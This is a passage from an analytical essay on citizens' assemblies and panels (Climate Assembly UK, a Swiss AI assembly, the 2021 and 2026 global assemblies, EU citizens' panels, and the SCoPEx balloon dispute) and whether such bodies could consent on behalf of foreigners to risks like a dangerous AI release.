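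The members drew up 25 principles, and each could vote for eight. "Fairness within the UK" came second, after informing and educating everyone. Its full wording mentions the most vulnerable, affordability, jobs and UK regions, according to Real Sustainability's *The Path to Net Zero*. Climate Assembly UK warns that the vote shows what members saw as most important and that a low score doesn't mean they disagreed with an idea, so the result isn't evidence that they rejected fairness between countries. People abroad got more attention on the final weekend, when members could add their own recommendations. "International action and impacts" was among the themes of the 39 they passed.

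The Swiss assembly on AI had more freedom to choose its subjects. Over four days, its members heard from an AI researcher, two members of parliament and a specialist in technology policy, and chose five issues themselves. Three of their 20 proposals explicitly mention anything beyond Switzerland, in the EPFL AI Center's English translation:

- One would strengthen "national and international research" on AI.
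- Another would promote a label for work made by humans "in Switzerland and abroad".
- The third would protect copyright within a "national and international legal framework".

Two others come close. One would create a federal office for AI that respects Swiss values such as humanitarianism and diplomacy, and the other would teach the public about AI's effects, including "geopolitical" ones. None of the 20 mentions harm to people in other countries.

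The members of the Swiss assembly may well have cared about foreigners, but Switzerland does not lead in frontier AI, so its decisions put few people abroad in danger. An assembly that writes proposals for Swiss politicians will also naturally concentrate on what those politicians can do. The dangers were familiar, since 63 per cent of respondents to the survey that preceded the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 7 per cent thought that international organisations should have the main responsibility for governing AI, while 31 per cent chose the Swiss government. An American panel with a similarly open agenda could discuss AI for days and hardly mention the people who would bear most of the risk. To prevent this, its organisers would have to include the expected deaths abroad in the briefing.

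### An experiment that would test the question

No known study has measured how much weight citizens give to deaths abroad before and after they deliberate about a catastrophic risk. A suitable experiment would assign a random sample of Americans to four groups. The first would only answer questionnaires. The second would also read a briefing on a proposed AI release. The third would read it and then deliberate with other Americans, and the fourth would read it and then deliberate with both Americans and people from other countries. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of discussion from that of information, which the polls in Philadelphia and Brussels could not do cleanly.

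Researchers could measure the weight by offering each person two safety measures that cost the same, one that would prevent 1,000 deaths in the United States and one that would prevent a larger number abroad. They would raise the number abroad until the person switched to that measure. Someone who switched at 12,000 would have a weight of about 0.08 (1,000 ÷ 12,000). Researchers would ask separately how likely each person thought a catastrophe was and how much they expected Americans to gain, so as not to mistake a change in those beliefs for a change in concern for foreigners. Participants would also vote on the release, because people may judge causing deaths differently from failing to prevent them.

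The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 40 per cent of people have a weight above the panel's threshold after reading the briefing alone, and 50 per cent after discussing it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 385 people in each condition if everyone answered independently. But members of a discussion group influence one another. With groups of 12 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, researchers would need about 600 in each condition. None of the deliberative events described above had that many participants in total.

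Researchers could also vary the panel's instructions and whether it votes in secret. They would tell some groups that their duty was to protect the American public, and tell others to count every death equally. Within each set, half would vote in secret and half would have to explain their vote to other Americans. If the Southampton result carries over, members who had to explain themselves would give foreigners less weight.

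## The global assemblies of 2021 and 2026

Organisers have twice used a lottery to select a small group from the world's population. The Global Assembly of 2021 discussed the climate and ecological crisis, and a second assembly in early 2026 discussed food and climate change. Both met online. Neither dealt with AI, though some writers want a global assembly that would. The two assemblies are still the best evidence of what happens when people whom a national panel would leave out get seats.

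The political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly in 2011, as an alternative to an elected world parliament. *The Global Climate Assembly*, by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, summarises the reasoning. The United States would probably resist a parliament that rivalled its own institutions, and China would see worldwide elections as a threat to its sovereignty, but both might tolerate an assembly chosen by lottery. An earlier project, World Wide Views, had consulted citizens in many countries before UN environmental conferences. Its participants met for a day in separate national groups, so people from different countries did not discuss the issues with each other.

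### Choosing the 2021 members

In July 2021 an algorithm picked 100 points on a map of the world, favouring places where more people live and capping the number for the largest countries. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), the main evaluation of the project, reports that China and India had 18 points each, the United States five and Nigeria three. Forty-nine countries and territories had at least one. Mexico, Japan and Vietnam had none. Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, also had none.

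The organisers then looked for a "community host" near each point, usually a local charity or community group. Each host had to find four to six candidates living within 200 kilometres, and later gave the chosen person a computer, an internet connection and an interpreter if needed. The hosts put forward 675 people. A second lottery chose one person from each point so that the group would match the world's population in gender, age, education and opinion on climate change.

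The members closely matched the world's population on those measures. Half were women. About 32 per cent had never attended school or had left before the age of 12, almost exactly the world figure. Another measure was attitude to climate change, which 32 per cent did not regard as a global crisis, compared with 33 per cent in a UN survey. People who had stayed in education until at least 20 were somewhat overrepresented, at 21 per cent instead of 16. According to the organisers (Global Assembly, 2022), 99 people took part and 98 stayed to the end.

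In a pure lottery, everyone on Earth would have the same chance of selection. The choice of points came fairly close to that, but the choice of candidates did not. A circle with a radius of 200 kilometres is nearly as large as England, and in the most crowded parts of Asia it holds more than 50 million people. Many such areas have no list of residents from which to draw names. The organisers' *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* therefore required hosts to approach people in the street or knock on doors, and a separate protocol required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate. Two of the organisers, Claire Mellier and Rich Wilson, describe the recruitment this way in a Carnegie Endowment article (2023).

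Curato and colleagues found that many hosts had instead recruited people they knew. Some members knew their hosts from language courses or work, and others called them friends. Pandemic lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite strangers to an online political event. One host in a Latin American city thought it dangerous to stop people in the street and said candidates had to be "people who are in your life".

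So a friend of the host who got into the pool had about a one-in-seven chance of a seat, while a stranger at the other end of the district had no chance. Balancing the group by age and education doesn't correct for this, because people who know the staff of a local charity may think differently from neighbours of the same age and schooling. Curato and colleagues also consider a more forgiving view, that in close-knit communities any recruiter will know the candidates personally. That is a fair defence of a host in a village, but a weaker defence of one recruiting across an area the size of England.

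### What 100 people can represent

Even a perfect lottery could leave large populations out of a group of 100, in which each member stands for nearly 80 million people. A group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, roughly the population of Germany or Turkey, would have no member in about 37 per cent of such lotteries (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The countries and territories that had a point in 2021 are home to about 78 per cent of the world's people, so more than a fifth of humanity had no compatriot in the assembly.

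Chance can also change the result of a vote. Suppose 55 per cent of the world's adults would oppose an AI release after hearing the evidence. A majority of a random group of 100 would still approve it about 13 per cent of the time. With 1,000 members, that risk falls below one in a thousand. A group of 100 can therefore reveal a large majority in world opinion, but it is unreliable when opinion is closely divided.

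Its membership still suits a global risk far better than a national panel's does. Americans held 5 per cent of the places in 2021, close to their share of about 4 per cent of the expected deaths in the earlier example.

### From October to December 2021

The members met for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six people from nearby time zones, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and came together on Saturdays. Their task was to say how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way".

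A committee of nine advisers chose that question. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, the same committee prepared the information booklet and picked the speakers for October. The members had more influence over the December sessions. They suggested topics after watching COP26, the UN climate conference held in Glasgow that November, and the sessions covered the three most popular: education, enforcement and the energy transition.

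The 99 members could not draft a text together on a video call, so notetakers recorded what they said in their groups and four editors merged similar comments into draft statements. The groups commented on the drafts, the editors revised them, and the members voted on each statement separately. Each statement needed a simple majority, and all of them passed at the first vote.

The result was the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. Members presented a first version at COP26 on 1 November and approved the final one on 18 December. It calls on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, with each country's share of the effort depending on its means and past emissions. It also calls for adding a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and for outlawing ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature.

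The Global Assembly presents this attention to other countries as an advantage over national assemblies, and notes that Climate Assembly UK ranked global fairness only 19th among its principles. The comparison gives some support to that claim, but the difference may be due to the question as much as to the members. The Global Assembly's question contained the word "fair" and was about humanity, whereas the British question was about reaching a British target.

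Anyone who didn't get a seat in the main assembly could organise a **community assembly**, a local meeting of three to eight hours that used the same materials. About 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. These meetings let more people discuss the question, but participants chose to attend rather than being selected by lottery, so they can't represent people who didn't attend. The organisers concede that the link between these meetings and the main assembly still needed work.

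### Language, connections and manners

Curato and colleagues based their evaluation on 63 interviews, six rounds of surveys, observation of the sessions, transcripts and media coverage. Only 13 of the interviews were with members, and the researchers deliberately chose people in difficult circumstances, so their stories aren't typical of the whole group. The evaluators' findings are critical, even though they had ties to the assembly. They took no part in design decisions, but Nicole Curato, who led the work, chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and Curato's research centre was a founding partner.

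Sixty-four per cent of members needed an interpreter because the common language was English. Some interpreters reduced a long personal story to one sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's interpreter was giving opinions that the speaker had not expressed. Such errors would be much more serious if members were deciding whether to accept a risk of death rather than discussing climate policy, because nobody can give permission through an interpreter who changes their answer.

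Most of the members interviewed had trouble with their internet connection. Some borrowed generators or travelled at night to a town with electricity. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Everyone received the same $600, although some had to spend it on equipment or a safe place to work.

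The evaluators' main criticism is that members learned a lot but deliberated little. Many described the assembly as a classroom, with the facilitator as teacher. Facilitators worked from a detailed script that most of them had not helped write, though the organisers adjusted it when facilitators complained. Most experts appeared in recorded videos, so members often had no expert to question. One member from Central Africa trusted only the experts and the facilitator, and would not accept answers from other members.

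Politeness also inhibited discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member in their group. Contact between nationalities may have made Europeans warmer towards one another in the Europolis poll, but here it kept a member from making the kind of complaint that a global assembly exists to hear. A Nigerian might be equally reluctant to criticise an American AI company in front of an American. Organisers could reduce the problem by letting people from affected countries meet separately before the mixed sessions.

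Members' opinions varied less than their backgrounds. Nearly a third had told recruiters that they didn't see climate change as a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. They also found little about adapting to climate change and almost no fundamental criticism of capitalism. The same views were scarce among the expert advisers, who had decided to concentrate on what governments could do within five years. The evaluators suspect that this choice shaped the discussion. Some members may have changed their minds, and others may have had no firm view at first, since many felt they knew too little to answer the recruiters' question. But an assembly on AI would depend even more on its briefing. If the same few experts estimated the risk of catastrophe and chose the witnesses, members from 49 countries might do little more than ratify those experts'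 view.

### What the declaration changed

The organisers had no invitation from any international institution when they started. By November they had won an endorsement from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and speaking slots at five events in the part of COP26 reserved for accredited participants. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that Alok Sharma, the British minister who presided over the conference, called the assembly "a fantastic initiative" and spoke of bringing citizens' voices into the heart of COP26. It also reported that members would present their views on the sidelines of the talks.

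Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the 2021 assembly had influenced global climate policy, and Mellier and Wilson judge that it had limited effect on the COP26 climate conference. The question was so broad that the answers gave negotiators little to act on. The organisers also knew more about running assemblies than about climate diplomacy, and some had assumed from the start that institutions would ignore the recommendations. The evaluators found only 56 online articles in English about the assembly.

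The organisers prefer to judge the 2021 assembly as a prototype, and by that standard they have a good case. The share of members who were very interested in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53 per cent at the start to 69 per cent at the end, and the share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49 to 29 per cent. In the evaluators' survey, 97 per cent of those who answered called the experience quite or very valuable. The organisers also report that 94 per cent of members thought the assembly could make at least some difference. However, members had mixed feelings about whether world leaders had taken up their recommendations. One member from Western Asia said that leaders hadn't listened to the people before and wouldn't now.

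### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The second assembly had government backing from the start. The Coalition for a Global Citizens' Assembly, an alliance of governments and civil society organisations, convened it in support of Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate conference. In November 2025 the presidency launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect the assembly and thousands of local meetings to the UN climate talks. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) calls this a "direct, formal role" for ordinary citizens and quotes a Brazilian official promising to present the findings at the UN's climate meeting in Bonn the following summer.

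The organisers kept the basic method and changed several details, which they set out in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 | 105 |
| Countries and territories | 49 | At least 60 |
| Candidates sought at each point | 4 to 6 | 5 to 10 |
| Places most exposed to climate change | No extra weight | Slightly more likely to be chosen |
| Time together | 68 hours | 42 hours |
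| Subject | The climate and ecological crisis | Food, in the context of climate change |

Giving extra weight to exposed places answers one of the criticisms of the 2021 assembly. It moves from giving everyone an equal chance of selection towards giving the most say to the people most deeply affected. The same adjustment would matter less for the worst AI risks, because an engineered pandemic could reach almost anyone. Requiring a minimum number of countries made the group more varied, but most countries still had no member. Community hosts still recruited the candidates, which was the weakest part of the 2021 lottery.

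The members met from 17 January to 14 March 2026 and agreed on 22 "Calls to Action". Wilson, who now works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisations behind the assembly, describes these calls in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Members wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices instead of output. They also wanted governments to protect forests and phase down industrial meat, dairy and egg production. They rejected the idea that shoppers should carry the burden, and called for binding rules and penalties for companies and governments that profit from clearing forests.

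Each call had the support of at least 85 per cent of members. Support for phasing down industrial animal production rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among members from livestock-farming communities. These demands were more specific than those of 2021, and some would cost particular people money, so this was a harder test of whether strangers from different countries could agree. Wilson attributes the change to time and evidence, but reports no control group and does not separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. The evaluators' findings from 2021 are also a reason to ask who chose the evidence.

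Governments have responded little. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers shared the results with policymakers, scientists and journalists during London Climate Action Week in June 2026. Neither it nor Wilson's account mentions a government that has adopted any of the 22 calls. Wilson writes that it is now up to governments whether to listen. Brazil's support gave the members a route into the UN process, but no government had promised to act on what they said.

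### Whether a better assembly could give consent

The two assemblies showed that people with little schooling, no shared language and unreliable electricity can learn about a complicated global problem together and agree on what to do. An assembly on AI would not fail simply because its members came from around the world.

Both assemblies proposed policies for dangers that already existed. Neither asked its members to let someone else endanger them, and nobody needed their permission to go ahead. The 2021 members approved every statement put to them. Curato and colleagues observed that they hardly discussed the trade-offs, and that they supported the ecocide proposal on broad principles without looking closely at how it would work. This record doesn't show that a global assembly would refuse an attractive but dangerous AI release, or that its members would understand what they were accepting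 if they approved it.

Organisers could fix some of the faults with more money and time. They could train interpreters, put experts in the room, enlarge the group to 1,000 and hire survey firms to recruit strangers. These changes would make the assembly a better guide to what people worldwide would think if they studied the question.

The assembly's lack of power is a different kind of problem, because governments could fix it if they wanted to. The European Union's official panels already have the institutional backing that the 2021 assembly lacked, and a treaty could go further by requiring the United States to respect a global assembly's refusal. The difficulty is political. Dryzek and colleagues hoped that the American and Chinese governments would find an assembly less threatening than a world parliament, but an assembly seems harmless in large part because it is advisory. The American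 government would feel very threatened by a body with five Americans among its 100 members and a veto over American companies.

Giving the members more power would still not turn their approval into everyone's consent. Indonesia had four of the 100 places in 2021. The other 270 million Indonesians didn't choose those four people and couldn't remove them. According to the evaluation's glossary, members "represented only themselves", although together they resembled the world. A flawless lottery wouldn't change that, so the problem is with the idea itself rather than how it was carried out.

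An American panel has the same fault, but Congress could give it political authority. No world legislature exists to do that for a global assembly. The nearest substitute would be a treaty in which many governments agreed to accept the assembly's decisions. Its authority would then come from those governments, and would be weakest in countries whose people can't remove their rulers. In those countries, a seat in the assembly might also be an ordinary person's only chance to speak.

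Mass participation wouldn't amount to worldwide consent either. The organisers of the 2021 assembly hoped for a permanent one that would involve more than 10 million people a year by 2030. At 10 million a year, with nobody taking part twice, it would take about 820 years to include everyone now alive. Attending a local discussion also doesn't mean agreeing to be put at risk.

A global assembly's refusal deserves more respect than its approval, because a refusal doesn't give up anyone's claim against being endangered. If the United States gave a global assembly a veto, people in other countries would gain protection from American AI releases without anyone pretending they had consented. The veto would still need a fair procedure, because a refusal can also deprive them of benefits.

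An advisory assembly could also help an American panel that wanted to make decisions outsiders could reasonably accept. A group that included people from Lagos and Jakarta could tell the panel which safeguards or share of the benefits would change the group's answer. It would have to do so in advance, because the 2026 assembly took about six months from the lottery of locations to the last session, far too long for the 30-day window in the June executive order. A global assembly that met occasionally could set limits for future systems but could not examine each release.

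## The European Citizens' Panels

The European Union is better placed than any organiser of a global assembly to give people from different countries a joint say, because it can already make laws that bind all of them. Since 2021 it has brought together citizens from all its member states, chosen by lottery, to give it advice. Europolis, a research project, gathered Europeans in a similar way in 2009. The EU's panels are the closest existing model for a panel that shares a decision between countries, though none of them has had to approve a dangerous technology.

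### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The Conference on the Future of Europe was a public consultation that ran from May 2021 to May 2022. The European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the European Commission (the EU's executive) led it jointly. It included four citizens' panels with 200 places each. One discussed the economy, education and digital technology, another democracy and security, a third climate and health, and the fourth migration and the EU's role in the world. Each panel met for three weekends, first in Strasbourg, then online, and finally in Dublin, Florence, Warsaw or Maastricht.

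Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022) evaluated the panels for the Commission in *Study on the Citizens’ Panels as part of the Conference*. The polling company Kantar mostly dialled random telephone numbers and recruited people who fitted quotas for country, age, gender, education, employment, and urban or rural residence. In six countries, at most 1 per cent of those contacted agreed to take part. About 700 people attended each round of sessions, and Poland filled fewer than two-thirds of its places.

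The organisers reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, which made them 3.7 times as likely to be selected as people aged 26 to 54. One argument for this is that young people will live with the results for longest. The argument could apply to AI too, since a young person killed in a catastrophe loses more years of life, but reserving places by age means giving up an equal chance of selection for everyone.

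The organisers set no quota for opinions, and two-thirds of the members surveyed had a positive image of the EU, compared with 45 per cent of the EU population. Some of the gap may come from the survey, because only 61 per cent of members answered and they did so after a weekend in the European Parliament. But people who like the EU are probably more willing to give up three weekends for it. An AI panel could similarly attract too many enthusiasts or worriers unless its organisers balanced members' attitudes to AI, as the 2021 Global Assembly did with attitudes to climate change.

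### Interpreters, experts and silent members

Members could speak in any of the EU's 24 official languages and worked mostly in groups of about a dozen people, with four or five languages in each. Jones and colleagues praise the interpreters but found that the pauses for interpretation made members deliver statements instead of answering one another. The groups drafted their recommendations in a shared spreadsheet, where machine translation in one case turned "curriculum" into "qualification". Machine translation is much better now, so organisers could avoid many of these errors.

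Observers also found that at least one member said nothing in 6 of the 16 groups they watched on the first weekend, and in 9 of the 12 they watched online. On the final weekend, a few outspoken people largely drove the recommendations in half of the groups observed. Yet 95 per cent of the members surveyed that weekend agreed that everyone had had an opportunity to express a view. Silent members have less influence over a text that a group drafts together than over a yes-or-no question, where everybody's vote counts equally.

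The EU institutions chose the experts, most of whom were academics. Members received no introduction to the EU's powers, and some recommended things the EU was already doing or had no authority to do. In the last session, officials checked the answers to members' factual questions for accuracy and "neutrality" before the members saw them. Members referred to the experts in only 3 of the 12 groups observed that weekend, so these checks probably gave the officials little influence. An AI panel would rely on such answers much more, so a government that wanted a release to go ahead should not check them.

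### From the panels to 49 proposals

A panel adopted a recommendation only if it received 70 per cent of the votes cast. None of the three recommendations about minorities reached that level. A high threshold favours whoever benefits if nothing changes. The same threshold on an American panel would therefore protect the people at risk if the vote were on approving an AI release, but work against them if it were on adding a safeguard for foreigners.

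Each panel then sent 20 members to the Conference's plenary. Together they held 80 of about 450 seats, while politicians from the European and national parliaments held 216. Oleart (2023), in *The political construction of the 'citizen turn' in the EU*, explains that formal approval depended on the European Parliament, the national parliaments, the Council and the Commission. The citizens also supported the final report, but their support was not binding.

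The citizens had expected to be at the centre of the plenary, but many politicians had not expected this. Some politicians walked out halfway through or used their time to talk about something else. When one citizen complained that nobody was listening, all 80 stood up in protest. The organisers then gave the citizens more speaking time and better preparation, and Jones and colleagues report that the discussions improved.

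The plenary adopted 49 proposals, which together cite every recommendation the panels passed. But a cited recommendation can offer little support for the proposal that cites it. One panel asked politicians to represent their voters, especially young people, more responsibly. The final report cites that request in support of giving citizens a greater say in who becomes president of the Commission, possibly through a direct election. A French national panel had asked for a direct election, but the European panel's recommendation did not mention one. Officials could similarly cite an AI panel's request for strong safeguards in support of a release with weak ones.

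### Critics of the "citizen turn"

Oleart, a political scientist who observed two of the panels and all the plenary sessions that citizens attended, describes a "citizen turn" in the EU, which used to seek legitimacy by consulting organised groups and now seeks it by consulting individuals directly. In Oleart's view, this takes the politics out of democracy. Parties, trade unions and campaign groups bring conflicts into the open, and they give influence to people who have little of their own, such as factory workers and refugees. The panels' members mostly heard from supposedly neutral experts and produced what Oleart calls a "wish list", without having to choose between the programmes of rival parties or decide whose interests should come first.

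Other critics also object to the absence of organisations. *The Conference on the Future of Europe as a technopopulist experiment* (Invernizzi Accetti and Reho, 2022) argues that the Conference made both technocracy and populism worse, and that parties are central to making the EU democratic. European Democracy Hub's *Mass politics and collective actors in EU democratic innovation* extends the criticism to the panels that followed.

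The institutions insisted on neutrality because officials who ran the Conference wanted to protect members from undue influence, and because the three institutions disagreed even over which experts to invite. Jones and colleagues found no significant case of a facilitator steering a discussion and judged that the panels had met their objectives. Meyer-Ohlendorf (2022), in *The Conference on the Future of Europe*, also calls the panels a success because their recommendations shaped the Conference's outcome, but wants future panels to have a clearer scope and a membership that reflects people's political convictions.

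An AI panel judging a single release would not produce a wish list, because the question already involves a trade-off. Excluding organised groups would do more damage. A Nigerian trade union or church, for example, could give evidence to an American panel and campaign in public. If the organisers excluded such groups to stay neutral, outsiders would lose one of their few ways to reach the panel's members.

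### The Commission's later panels

In September 2022 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to make citizens' panels a regular part of EU democracy. The Commission has since run nine, without the Parliament or the Council. In recent panels, about 150 members have met for three weekends to discuss one subject. The first three, in 2022 and 2023, covered food waste, virtual worlds, and studying or training abroad. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023) saw "huge potential" in them but called for greater ambition. Panels on energy efficiency and on hatred in society followed in 2024.

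| Subject | Final session | Place in EU policy |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's long-term budget | May 2025 | Annexed to the Commission's budget proposal |
| Fairness between generations | November 2025 | Advice for a strategy published in March 2026 |
| Preparing for emergencies | May 2026 | Advice on carrying out a strategy adopted in March 2025 |
| Democratic resilience | November 2026 | Handed to a Commission vice-president |

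The budget panel has the clearest link to legislation. According to Mehr Demokratie's *23 recommendations on the EU budget*, the Commission annexed the panel's recommendations to its proposal for the next long-term budget. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget* adds that members returned in February 2026 to hear what had become of their advice. That is better follow-up than either global assembly received. But the annex doesn't show whether the Commission changed anything in response, and the budget depends on national governments and the Parliament.

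The panel on emergencies came closest to the subject of catastrophic risk. Its members advised on how to implement an existing plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens shape crisis strategy as 150 voices deliver final thoughts* (2026). Their 20 recommendations could improve Europe's response to a disaster, but nobody had asked them how much risk of disaster to accept. The latest panel, whose subjects included artificial intelligence, delivered 23 recommendations on 22 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. It is too early to look for any effect on law.

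The Commission has improved its lotteries. For the panel on fairness between generations, recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places across the EU, as Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly* describes. The 2021 Global Assembly also planned to recruit door to door but often failed to do so.

The Commission still decides how much influence the panels have. In December 2021, one of the Conference's panels proposed a new assembly every 12 to 18 months under a legally binding framework, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU citizens panel recommends European citizens panels*. The Commission has convened panels more often than that, but it picks the subjects and decides what to do with the recommendations.

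### Authority that the panels did not have to create

When the Commission turns a panel's advice into a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council pass it, the law binds people in Malta and Germany alike. On most subjects it binds them even if their own government voted against it. Each country accepted this arrangement by ratifying the EU's treaties. Its citizens elect members of the Parliament, its companies can challenge EU decisions in court, and it can leave, as Britain did. A panel can therefore be useful without any authority of its own, because institutions that have authority can act on its advice.

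The nearest global equivalent is the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto those decisions, so the council could not restrain either country.

The panel on migration and foreign affairs wanted majority voting to replace unanimity for everything except admitting new members and changing the EU's fundamental principles. A citizen who attended the plenary complained that politicians were unwilling to discuss recommendations that required treaty changes. European governments hesitate to give up their vetoes even after decades of making law together, so the United States and China are unlikely to accept majority decisions on their most valuable technology.

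### Sharing seats between large and small countries

The Conference's organisers divided the places between countries by degressive proportionality, the European Parliament's rule that larger countries get more seats in total but fewer per person. Each panel also had to include at least one woman and one man from every member state, according to a planning memo from the European University Institute in Florence. With 27 member states, that guarantee covered 54 of each panel's 200 places.

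A citizen of Malta had about a 16 in a million chance of being selected, while a citizen of Germany, France, Italy or Spain had less than a 1.5 in a million chance. Jones and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that strict proportionality would have given Germany, France and Italy half the places between them, and Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg less than one member each per panel.

At world scale, the same guarantee could not fit into a panel of 200, because two places for each of the UN's 193 members comes to 386. To keep the guaranteed places at 27 per cent of the total, the assembly would need about 1,430 members (386 ÷ 0.27). The table assumes that it has that many and divides the remaining 1,044 places by population:

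| Country | Places by population alone | Places with two guaranteed | Chances per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 255 | 188 | 0.13 |
| United States | 60 | 46 | 0.13 |
| Switzerland | 2 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Tuvalu | 0 | 2 | 200 |

Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so each would be roughly 1,500 times as likely to be selected as someone in India. The three dozen or so UN members with fewer than a million people would together hold over 70 places, more than the United States. In the EU, the Maltese have a tenfold advantage as part of a bargain that persuades small countries to accept common laws. An advantage of 1,500 to 1 is much harder to defend when everyone faces the same chance of being killed.

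Small countries have a reason to want guaranteed places, since a lottery based on population alone would almost never pick anyone from Tuvalu. Jones and colleagues suggest that future European panels could use broad regions instead of nationalities. A global assembly could similarly guarantee places to the Pacific islands as a group, which would ensure they were included without raising each islander's chance of selection as much as guaranteeing places to every country would.

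### People on the other side of the EU's border

A panel drawn from the whole EU would still leave out most of the people at risk from frontier AI. In the earlier example, the release would cause about 4,500 expected deaths among the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants and 77,500 elsewhere, so nearly 95 per cent of the expected deaths would occur outside the EU.

The Conference also limited selection to EU citizens, according to Conference on the Future of Europe's *The European Citizens' Panels*. That excluded everybody abroad and more than 20 million people who lived in the EU with other nationalities, so non-EU citizens had no vote on the panel that discussed migration. The plenary was slightly more open, because the organisers invited representatives from Ukraine and the Western Balkans. Most of those countries hoped to join the EU. The organisers did not extend a similar invitation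 to the African and Asian countries from which many migrants came.

The panels could have heard from people outside the EU as witnesses, but the experts came mainly from universities and policy work. Jones and colleagues write that members heard references to people affected by EU policies, such as international workers, without hearing from them directly.

Although the panel included no outsiders, several recommendations in the Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens' Panel 4* (2022) would limit what Europe could do to foreigners. The members asked for border facilities that respect migrants' human rights, stricter rules on exporting waste, and restrictions on imports from countries that allow child labour. They would send a joint European army outside Europe only with a mandate from the UN Security Council, and they wanted development projects in migrants' home countries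 to go ahead only where those countries had agreed to the terms.

Other recommendations put European interests first. The members wanted to admit workers according to the needs of European labour markets and to screen economic migrants before they left home. They didn't ask what happens to a hospital in Ghana when its nurses leave for Europe, a question a Ghanaian member might have raised.

The panel also observed, in its recommendation on nuclear energy, that an accident would affect several countries, and concluded that Europeans should discuss the technology together while respecting each country's sovereignty. But the people of Geneva had no seat on the panel, because Switzerland is not in the EU. France's Bugey nuclear plant is about 70 kilometres from the city, and an accident there could affect its residents before most EU citizens.

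## Solar geoengineering tests and objections from abroad

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. It would affect people wherever they live, unlike a French reactor, which puts the people of Geneva at risk because they live near it. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would release tiny reflective particles about 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

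*Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) explains that large-scale spraying could start lowering the average global temperature within months. The cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall, and climate models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier. The particles don't stay up for long, so the spraying would have to continue. If it suddenly stopped, temperatures could rise very quickly, which researchers call termination shock. No government could keep the effects inside its own borders, so one country's spraying could change rainfall in another.

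Nobody has yet done solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate. The disputes so far have been about small tests and launches that could hardly have hurt anyone, but people in other countries objected anyway.

### The balloon flight planned at Kiruna

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a project of the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, they planned to release 100 grams to 2 kilograms of particles from a balloon, measure how the material spread, and compare the results with computer simulations. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee for the project in 2019.

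The team first needed to check its equipment. The Keutsch Group at Harvard planned a flight for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. It would have tested the balloon's winch, propellers, power and communications. The balloon would have carried no particles and no device to release them. By one estimate, more than 300 balloons flew into the stratosphere in 2019, so the flight itself would have been routine.

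The laboratory says it chose Sweden because no American operator could offer a suitable launch that early in the summer. But the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people, writes in *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* that Indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped SCoPEx from going ahead there. Both explanations could be partly true, since the team had considered several American sites over the years.

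Kiruna lies in Sápmi, the Saami homeland, which covers parts of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a University of Bristol study of the dispute, found that the SCoPEx team had not consulted the Saami. The study reports that the Saami Council learned of the flight in February 2021 from two campaign groups, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group.

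On 24 February the council and three Swedish environmental groups asked the advisory committee to cancel the flight. Their letter, the Saami Council's *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), warned that stratospheric spraying could have catastrophic consequences and might weaken efforts to cut emissions. It also objected that Harvard had itself appointed the committee, that almost all the members were US citizens or residents, and that none represented Sweden.

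The SCoPEx team had argued that no single research project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical or who should decide on its use. The signatories replied that the technology was too dangerous to treat like other research, so those questions had to be answered first. They wanted all development to stop until there was "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

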